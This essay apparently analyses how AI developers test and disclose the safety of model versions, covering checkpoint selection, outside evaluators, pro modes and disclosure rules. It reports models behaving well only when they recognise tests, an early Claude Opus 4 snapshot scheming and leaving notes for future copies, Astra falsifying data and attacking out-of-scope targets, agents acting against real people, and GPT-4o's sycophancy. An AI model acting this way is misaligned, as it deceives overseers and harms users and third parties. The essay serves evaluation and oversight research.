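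There are several ways in which an unsafe model could get through. The training may have taught it to behave well in situations that resemble the tests and nowhere else. It may have recognised the tests and behaved well only for that reason. Or it may have been lucky. Suppose that every snapshot has the same hidden fault, and that the tests catch it 90% of the time. A developer who tests one snapshot has a 10% chance of missing the fault. If the developer tests *n* snapshots and releases the first to pass, the chance that a faulty model gets through is

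1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ten snapshots, this is 65%. The calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats the results as independent. Snapshots from the same training run resemble each other, so a fault that the tests catch in one will usually show up in the next. The effect is still real, though, and the problem is similar to choosing the best of many variants on a leaderboard.

One answer is that developers should act on what they find. If a test reveals a fault and further training really removes it, the later pass is good news. Earlier snapshots also provide evidence, because a model learning to deceive its testers would probably have made mistakes before it became good at it. This argument is fairly convincing for a model with limited abilities, but weaker for one that can already recognise tests and conceal its reasoning.

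The best response is for the developer to hold some tests back and not use them for training or for choosing a snapshot. In the example, a new test that also catches the fault 90% of the time would reduce the chance of missing it from 65% to 6.5%. This works only if the new test can fail independently of the old ones, and a model that has learned to recognise tests in general might pass both.

OpenAI's practice seems to have improved in this respect. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI says that its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, came from the same data as the training, and warns that the results do not show how the model would handle new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI built two alignment tests after training had finished. In one, a second model blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. The other used barriers in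 the work environment, such as denied access to a file. Astra tried to get around these in 19% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI published such a high failure rate, it is less likely to have simply adjusted the model until it passed.

A third test fell between these two approaches. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in some very hard hacking tasks. It had trained Astra not to cheat in other settings, but says it did not build training exercises to match this test. Astra attacked none of the targets, while Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs.

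OpenAI also held back an automated attacker from Astra's training and used it to write half of the prompts in its jailbreak tests. On cybersecurity prompts, Astra resisted 91.5% of all attacks. Even if it resisted every attack from the familiar half, it must have resisted at least 83% of the others, so its robustness carried over to new attackers. Separate scores for the two halves would have shown exactly how well. Sol resisted only 59% of the same attacks, but this comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

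A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test has been held back, so OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees and let each model continue from the same point. Astra took 34 actions that a monitor flagged as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check cannot remove cases in which a model suspects a test but does not write that down, and Astra is much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In passages of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed instructions about its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

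## What outside evaluators were given to test, 2025 to 2026

Developers also ask outside organisations to test their models before launch. These organisations have less reason to hope for a good result and may notice problems the developer missed. But they can test only what the developer gives them, which is a checkpoint if the model is still being trained.

METR, a nonprofit, typically takes at least one to two weeks to measure an unreleased model's time horizon, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR first sets up access controls and works out how the new interface behaves. It then chooses a harness, adjusts it on a small set of tasks, and runs each task in a larger set six times. Finally, several people review any runs in which the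 model may have cheated. The runs alone, about 1,000 in total, could in theory finish in a day.

The developer decides when to give evaluators access. Early access leaves time to fix the problems they find, but their findings may no longer apply to the release version. Evaluators who get access later produce fewer findings, though these fit the release version better.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

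Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and concluded that the snapshot "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model". According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the advice covered internal use as well as public release.

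Anthropic published the advice in the model's *System Card* (2025). It attributed the behaviour largely to a fault in early snapshots, which followed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily, and said it had not yet mitigated this in the version Apollo tested. Anthropic did not repeat Apollo's full set of tests on the release version, but it tried similar prompts and found that this version deceived and sabotaged about as often as other recent models.

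Anthropic handled this better than OpenAI handled o1, because it explained what was wrong with the early version and tested the later one for the same problem. But readers have to take Anthropic's word that the fix worked, since Apollo, which reported the problem, did not check it. A participant in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it strange to receive such advice and then not hire Apollo again for the final tests. The participant thought companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions were far worse.

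*Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when an audit turns up many obvious faults, the auditors have no time left for subtle ones. Apollo easily found cases in which the snapshot deferred too much to its system prompt. These cases may have kept Apollo from noticing other faults, or faults with another cause may have looked like deference. If so, a second round of tests after the deference was fixed could have taught Anthropic more than the first. The post still considers it quite unlikely that releasing Claude 4 would cause a catastrophe.

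The press mostly reported the version correctly. Fortune (2025) and Axios both made clear that the advice concerned an early version, and Wiggers (2025) said so in the headline, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic’s Claude*. But Axios left out another qualification. It quoted Apollo's description of the snapshot's attempts to write self-spreading programs, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, but omitted the end of the sentence. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* includes the ending, which says that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

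### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same test. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release. The test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that AISI had since received a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in six of ten attempts. AISI concluded that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change our estimates".

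Twice as many completions sounds like a large improvement, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish it. The 20 attempts produced nine completions. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would decide how those nine were divided between them. The probability that the newer checkpoint would get at least six is

[C(10,6)·C(10,3) + C(10,7)·C(10,2) + C(10,8)·C(10,1) + C(10,9)·C(10,0)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 18%,

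where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. A gap at least this wide in either direction would occur 37% of the time. Taken separately, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

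AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, is an attack on industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and the older one never did. AISI does not give the number of attempts for the older checkpoint. If it was also ten, the newer checkpoint completed nine of 20 attempts across both simulations and the older one completed three. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would lead by at least this much only about 3% of the time. The newer checkpoint was therefore probably better, but these results are not enough to tell whether it was slightly better or twice as good.

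Average progress would be a more sensitive measure than completions because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 5. The older checkpoint averaged 22 steps. AISI charted the newer checkpoint's progress but did not give the average in the text.

Reported results can also differ for the same model name. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while AISI's May post gives three of ten without explaining the difference. With only ten attempts, one run changes the score by ten percentage points.

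In AISI's posts, the older Mythos checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each have three completions, so Anthropic is ahead on this measure only with the newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) at least reports that the better results came from a newer version.

METR had also measured an early version. On 8 May 2026, it added "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its chart of time horizons, with a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Readers can infer from the label that a later version may perform differently, but METR does not say when the checkpoint dates from or how it differed from the version Anthropic's customers were using. METR also describes the measurements on the page as covering public models.

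When AISI used METR's result soon afterwards, it left out the label "early". A footnote to its May post calculated the doubling time of METR's time horizons with and without "Mythos Preview", although the same post carefully separated AISI's own two checkpoints. The missing label mattered little here, because including the model changed the doubling time only from 4.2 months to four. But anyone who combined AISI's newer result with METR's would be describing two different versions under one name.

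### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI included results from several outside organisations, which had not all tested the same thing:

| Evaluator | Version or configuration, as OpenAI describes it | Stated limits on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | "Near-final, representative version" | Three days, with visible reasoning for two |
| SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, plus two configurations with safeguards | None found |
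| Gray Swan | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | None found |
| AISI | "Astra" | Limited time, and no multi-step tests of whether monitors could follow the model |
| Irregular | "Astra" | None found |

Apollo received a much later version of Astra than it had of Opus 4, but had little time to test it. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet at maximum reasoning effort, about half of Apollo's samples included a statement by Astra that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

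AISI found more misbehaviour when it gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that were outside its task. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this fell to two of 500 runs (0.4%). Astra could not reach any real systems. OpenAI's own test with forbidden targets had recorded no attacks by Astra.

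In its own account, published on 28 September, AISI said that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that month, in "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests", that the rate was 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 29.2% is more than double the 12% in the system card, probably because the two figures come from different scenarios or ways of counting, so the difference doesn't show that the model changed.

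Switching off the classifiers that block harmful text does not change the model's weights, so AISI's result shows what Astra tends to do when no external safeguard stops it. Ordinary customers should see fewer such attacks because the public version refuses much advanced hacking work, and OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring may stop some of the rest. Nobody has reported the same test with those protections on, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

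The result is more relevant to security professionals who have Daybreak Blue, the setting with fewer cyber restrictions. They give Astra tasks that resemble AISI's, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before its monitoring intervenes. Based on AISI's second figure, an easy precaution may be to state clearly what the model is not allowed to touch.

Astra also often considered whether its simulated surroundings were fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in them. If it attacks only when it has recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks.

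Models other than Astra have taken such actions on the real internet, which makes the simulated attacks harder to dismiss. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI explained that AISI had turned off Sol's classifiers to measure its underlying capability. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI cautioned that customers could not buy the configurations it tested.

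Customers may have missed AISI's findings altogether. Socket, a software security company, notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch post left out the outside findings that appeared in the system card. Socket's headline mentions testing and AISI's title mentions simulations, but neither mentions that the classifiers were off.

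### Naming the version and testing again

METR's published policy is to release its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. The policy does not require METR to identify the checkpoint it tested or to repeat the measurement on the release version. METR labeled the Mythos Preview it tested as an early version, but did so voluntarily.

AISI depends on the developers' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it could compare two versions of Mythos Preview only because it received the second. In the Astra system card, OpenAI states how long Apollo had access but does not mention any right for evaluators to test the release version or have the checkpoint named. Unpublished contracts could include such rights, but an evaluator that had them would presumably use them more often.

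Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company, could see which checkpoints exist, ask what changed between them, and start a retest as soon as the release version is ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to match the commitment at OpenAI.

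A retest should also be quicker than the first test. METR spends much of its one to two weeks setting up access and finding a suitable harness, and most of that work would carry over to a later checkpoint of the same model. The automated tasks would be the easiest to repeat, as with o1's hacking challenges, though people would still have to review suspicious runs.

Even with access, the evaluator would need permission to publish the version's name and an unfavourable comparison, and the developer could still launch before the retest finished. A shortage of evaluation staff may be the bigger obstacle. METR already skips some releases because it has limited capacity, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon estimate.

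## Releases that rely on another model's results, 2025 to 2026

Developers sometimes release a model with few or no safety results of its own and refer readers to those of a related model. This avoids repeating tests that would probably produce the same results, but readers then have to judge how similar the two models are, often without knowing what the developer changed. The clearest examples come from OpenAI, which updates its models often and keeps a public log of the updates.

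### Addenda, updates and API releases

A developer that publishes an addendum at least states which earlier card still applies. In its card for o3 Operator, a version of o3 that controls a web browser, OpenAI lists "baseline safety training inherited from the o3 family" and refers readers to the card of an earlier Operator for details. It also gives new results for the risks of the product itself, such as prompt injection. OpenAI had written one additional test since the earlier Operator came out, but it could not compare the two models on that test because its infrastructure had changed too much to run it on the old one.

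Addenda can also build on one another. OpenAI's safety page, as copied on the website ConductAtlas, lists the GPT-5.2 card as an update to the GPT-5 card, and the GPT-5.2-Codex card as an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card. Anyone who wants the coding model's full safety record has to read all three cards and work out which results still hold.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025 only through the API (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). The model was more than a minor update, since it accepted about a million tokens of input and scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. On 14 May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that the model had gone through standard safety evaluations and that detailed results were in a newly launched online hub. Developers had already had access to the model for a month.

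OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", but it did not define that phrase. Releasing a model only through the API does little to reduce the need for a system card, because developers build the model into products that other people use.

Customers will find it hardest to notice changes that OpenAI makes without renaming the model. In January 2025, it extended GPT-4o's training data by seven months and reported gains in mathematics and science, but kept the name. On 10 January 2026, it shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended, which it restored 25 days later. Customers who used Extended later that month would probably have got worse results than a December test at that setting showed, even if the weights had stayed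 the same.

### The dispute over pro modes

OpenAI also sells high-compute "pro" modes of its reasoning models, such as o1 pro. It launched o3-pro on 10 June 2025 and reported that it consistently outperformed o3 on academic tests and that expert reviewers preferred its answers in every category. On safety, OpenAI wrote that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so "full safety details can be found in the o3 system card". OpenAI did not explain how the mode worked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3-pro may be too smart for small talk*, some observers believed that it ran each prompt several times and looked for a consensus.

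Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a system card should cover more than the model. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because little had changed, he thought it should say so. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro on the card's charts because its results would presumably differ from o3's.

The argument resumed in March 2026 with a forum post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"). They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. OpenAI had released it on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the system card covered only Thinking.

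Their evidence was indirect. Pro beat both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on four of five general benchmarks, once by only 0.1 points. They expected it to lead on tests of dangerous knowledge too, but had not run any of those tests. They had noticed the problem by accident with the previous model, when they spent $6,000 running GPT-5.2 Pro on a biology benchmark instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools performed about as well as Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for official safety results to compare with theirs and found none.

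A commenter replied that the pro modes appeared to use the same weights as the ordinary models, with scaffolding that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The commenter quoted OpenAI's statement about o3-pro and noted that OpenAI had not explicitly said the same about later pro modes, although its documentation implied it. Mahajan and the co-author then added a prominent correction. They acknowledged that pro modes had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro, that others had already noticed this, and that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably not a separate model. They also agreed that "system" would be a better word than "model", but left the title unchanged.

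They stood by their recommendation that a team of one to three people should be ready to test any major release that lacks a substantial card. They had never thought GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's classifiers and other protections also applied to it. The commenter suggested that such a team query the ordinary model many times, have a model choose the best answer, and compare that answer with a single answer.

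The correction refutes the claim that OpenAI had released untested weights. But attackers would use the best system they could buy, and extra compute may improve an attack as much as it improves a mathematics score. OpenAI accepts this in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which says that capability tests should use the best available scaffolds and "the highest-capability tier of system settings", which seems to include a pro mode.

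### When the base model's results carry over

In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI called the safety results for the ordinary reasoning model "strong proxies" for the pro mode and did not rerun those tests. It did test the pro mode on biology, because the ordinary model was near the High threshold, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before release.

| Base model | OpenAI's assessment in biology | Published safety tests of the pro mode |
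|---|---|---|
| o3 | Below High | None at launch |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Near the High threshold | Biological tests |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Treated as High | None found |

OpenAI chose the right case to test, since a modest gain is most likely to change the conclusion when the base model is just below a threshold. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a higher score from Pro in those areas would not have required new safeguards unless it approached Critical, the next level up.

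The inherited result is weaker evidence for o3-pro. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in all three risk categories it tracks, but that judgement applies to o3-pro only if the extra compute could not push it over a threshold. This is the safety-buffer argument again, except that the gain comes from compute instead of training. OpenAI gave no figures to support it.

The size of the possible gain depends partly on how many attempts the original test allowed. If a model succeeds with probability *p* in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

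1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A pro mode that made *k* attempts and always recognised a successful one would reach this figure. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. Because the test already allows this many attempts, Pro would probably have gained little by choosing among complete attempts.

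The model could gain much more by choosing among several tries at each step. If an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, a single attempt at the whole attack succeeds 11% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 84% of the time. If the model instead tries each step four times and always keeps a correct try, it completes the attack 98% of the time, with a quarter of the compute needed for 16 full attempts. No real system selects perfectly, but this approach suits hacking because the attacker can often see immediately whether a step has worked.

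Results from single attempts carry over less well. OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement based partly on 20 research problems, each of which had delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The best of the models it compared scored 8.33% with one attempt per problem. Eight independent attempts at that rate would include a correct answer about half the time. The real gain would be smaller, because successes probably cluster on the easier problems and the model must recognise a correct answer. Still, readers cannot tell from Thinking's score how Pro would have done.

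Results on harmful content should transfer better, provided the scaffolding does not tend to select bad answers. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, a failure rate of about 0.05%. If a pro mode generated eight answers and selected a violation whenever there was one, that rate would rise to about 0.37%. It would fall almost to zero if the mode always selected an acceptable answer when one was available.

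### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A pro mode that only adds compute does not change a model's weights, but an update with further training can alter its behaviour in ways that earlier results do not reveal. OpenAI finished rolling out such an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" in the release notes, but the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

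OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

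OpenAI had tested the combined update before launch. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Results from the other automated tests generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

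That user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please people who give ratings would do well in the trial.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted, since under its own rules for model behaviour, models should not be sycophantic. Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he said were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, looking for changes that could explain the flattery. This comparison is weak evidence about the cause because OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency measure, so the two versions could differ even if training alone caused the flattery.

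Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI had not announced the April update prominently because it had expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to explain even subtle updates in future, including their known limitations.

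OpenAI has kept this last promise unevenly. On 6 June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The release notes have an entry for the withdrawal but not for the deployment. The notes on updates to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March list improvements but no limitations. The o4-mini case is more encouraging about monitoring, which took only days to catch a problem that OpenAI had apparently missed before release.

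### When a change requires new tests

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must test a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards do not cover. The examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. If a model is below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no further safety measures. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

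This version no longer has the 2023 trigger based on effective compute, which the late changes to o1 would not have set off. But OpenAI can hardly discover an unexpected increase in capability without testing for it. The new rule also covers only a few severe risks, so the flattering version of GPT-4o would not have triggered it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, while describing the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document partly solves the problem of unexpected gains by providing for "light touch" evaluations, which are quick tests to find out whether an updated model needs more safeguards or a new report. OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time" when it releases an updated model.

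OpenAI makes a firmer commitment for models that fall under the EU's AI Act. It will reassess a model and update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks is no longer valid. Those grounds could include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses, or a serious incident.

OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will compare a model's capabilities with those at the report's last update, which is sensible because five successive releases that each gain three points on a test may all look minor but together gain 15. The check has an exception when OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception could apply quite often, since GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 came out 28 days apart. A planned release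 also may not happen, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a rule that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. The rule would apply to an update like GPT-4o's only if OpenAI put each update through these stages as if it were a new model, because the version customers already use has no later stage to reach.

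The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, centres on periodic assessments called Risk Reports. It has provisions on their scope, timing and external review, including when reviewers get access. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one justification for the rewrite that preceded this version. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

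A developer has a similar incentive when it decides whether an update is large enough to test, because calling the update minor saves time and money. External reviewers could challenge that decision only if they learned about updates the developer considered too small to report.

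## Disclosure standards and laws, 2025 to 2026

Outside rules can take some of these decisions away from developers, or at least let others see how developers made them. Since the summer of 2025, researchers have proposed standards for reporting AI tests, the European Union has published a code of practice, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. Readers of a safety score need to know which version the developer tested, and would prefer it to be the release version. STREAM, a voluntary standard, has an explicit rule on identifying the tested version. The three state laws have no such rule and do not expressly require tests of the release version, so their effect on both points depends largely on how regulators interpret more general wording.

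### STREAM's rule on the model version

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting a model's results on tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, the grading and the human scores used for comparison. A developer earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, depending on how fully it describes the test.

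To earn half a point for the model version, a developer must name the versions it tested and state whether any of them was identical to the one it deployed. It must also state whether each tested version had all the deployed model's safeguards or a reduced set. It can describe the versions once but must label every test with the version used. A developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions gets the full point if it also estimates how much their capabilities differ from the deployed model's.

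McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model called Apex 2.7. In two sentences of sample text, they name two versions, give an exact time stamp for each, and state that one is identical to the public release. A label this short takes little effort to write, so effort is no excuse for leaving it out.

The requirement for an estimate is lenient because there is no established method for making one. Developers can compare both versions on a benchmark where scores can still rise, or describe the extra training and its likely effects. A brief description in words also counts, so OpenAI's late addition to the o1 system card would probably have earned the full point, even though it included no scores comparing the two checkpoints.

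A comparison on the wrong benchmark can also mislead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example with two different models. OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format that required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that compared a checkpoint with the release version in the easier format might find no difference and wrongly conclude that its old results still held.

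STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. It would not have covered o1's hacking challenges or Apollo's tests for deception, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend the standard to cybersecurity. STREAM also assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for clearly describing tests on an old checkpoint, even if those tests are a poor guide to the product. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can share it with an independent body and include that body's confirmation in the report.

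The information must all be in one document, so a developer that explained its checkpoints only in a later blog post would get no credit for doing so. This seems right, because many readers of the o1 PDF never saw the section that OpenAI added to the web page.

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM checklist to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, and sent the grades to the companies for comment. All three graders had helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published their reports.

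| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

Each of 16 of the 23 criteria was met, fully or in part, by at least one report, so developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues highlighted three of these gaps: example questions, full details of how the testers got the best performance from the model, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. They did not single out the model version, which is mildly encouraging, but three reports from one spring are too few to show how the industry labels its checkpoints.

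### Rankings and shared records

A public ranking could pressure companies to report more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment, scored developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but said too little about their methods, and outsiders had trouble reproducing the results.

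The index measures general openness, so the fall does not show that companies became worse at identifying the version they tested. The ranking may also give them little incentive to improve. The index covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. The index's explanation is that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, they have no strong reason to publish details that might raise awkward questions about their scores.

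Two projects from June 2026 would instead make results easier to store and compare. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a common format with one record for each run of a test on one model. Each record has separate entries for when the test ran and when the record was created. A reader could compare the test date with the model's release date and notice a gap of several weeks. The gap would not prove that the weights had changed, because a developer may finish training and then wait to release the model, but the reader could ask the developer whether they had.

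*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines records of this kind with information about the benchmarks and presents them differently for different readers. Evaluators do not have to fill in every field, which makes the format easy to adopt, and even a partial record is useful. However, a developer that does not want to discuss its checkpoints can leave that entry blank.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

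Under Article 53 of the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation that includes how they tested the models and the results. They give this documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can meet these and other duties. According to the law firm AKD's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the Code and published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, which providers can use to record what the Act requires. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model that took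 more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

The Code is voluntary, as the experts who led the work on its Safety and Security chapter say in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A company that does not sign it must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

A company that follows the Safety and Security chapter must complete a full risk management process at each major deployment decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives as examples the release of a new model and a significant update to an existing one. The company submits a Model Report to the EU's AI Office that describes the model and the versions going on the market, gives the results of the risk assessment, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. However, a list of released versions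 does not by itself show which version produced each result.

The company must update the report if something seriously undermines those reasons, and OpenAI has written this duty into its own framework. The main question under the Code is therefore whether the earlier assessment still supports the decision to release. A developer could probably rely on an older checkpoint if it could explain why the later training made no important difference. The AI Office could question that explanation, but most outsiders would never see it.

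The Code also allows companies to rely partly on a different model. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless they show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Whether two models count as similarly safe depends partly on how they compare on benchmarks, so a company needs some results from the new model before it can rely on the old one. By contrast, the safety results OpenAI published for o3-pro came entirely from o3.

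This exemption does not fit an unreleased checkpoint, because the older model must already have been shown to comply and an intermediate checkpoint usually has no assessment of its own. It better suits a cheaper version of an existing model or a modest update.

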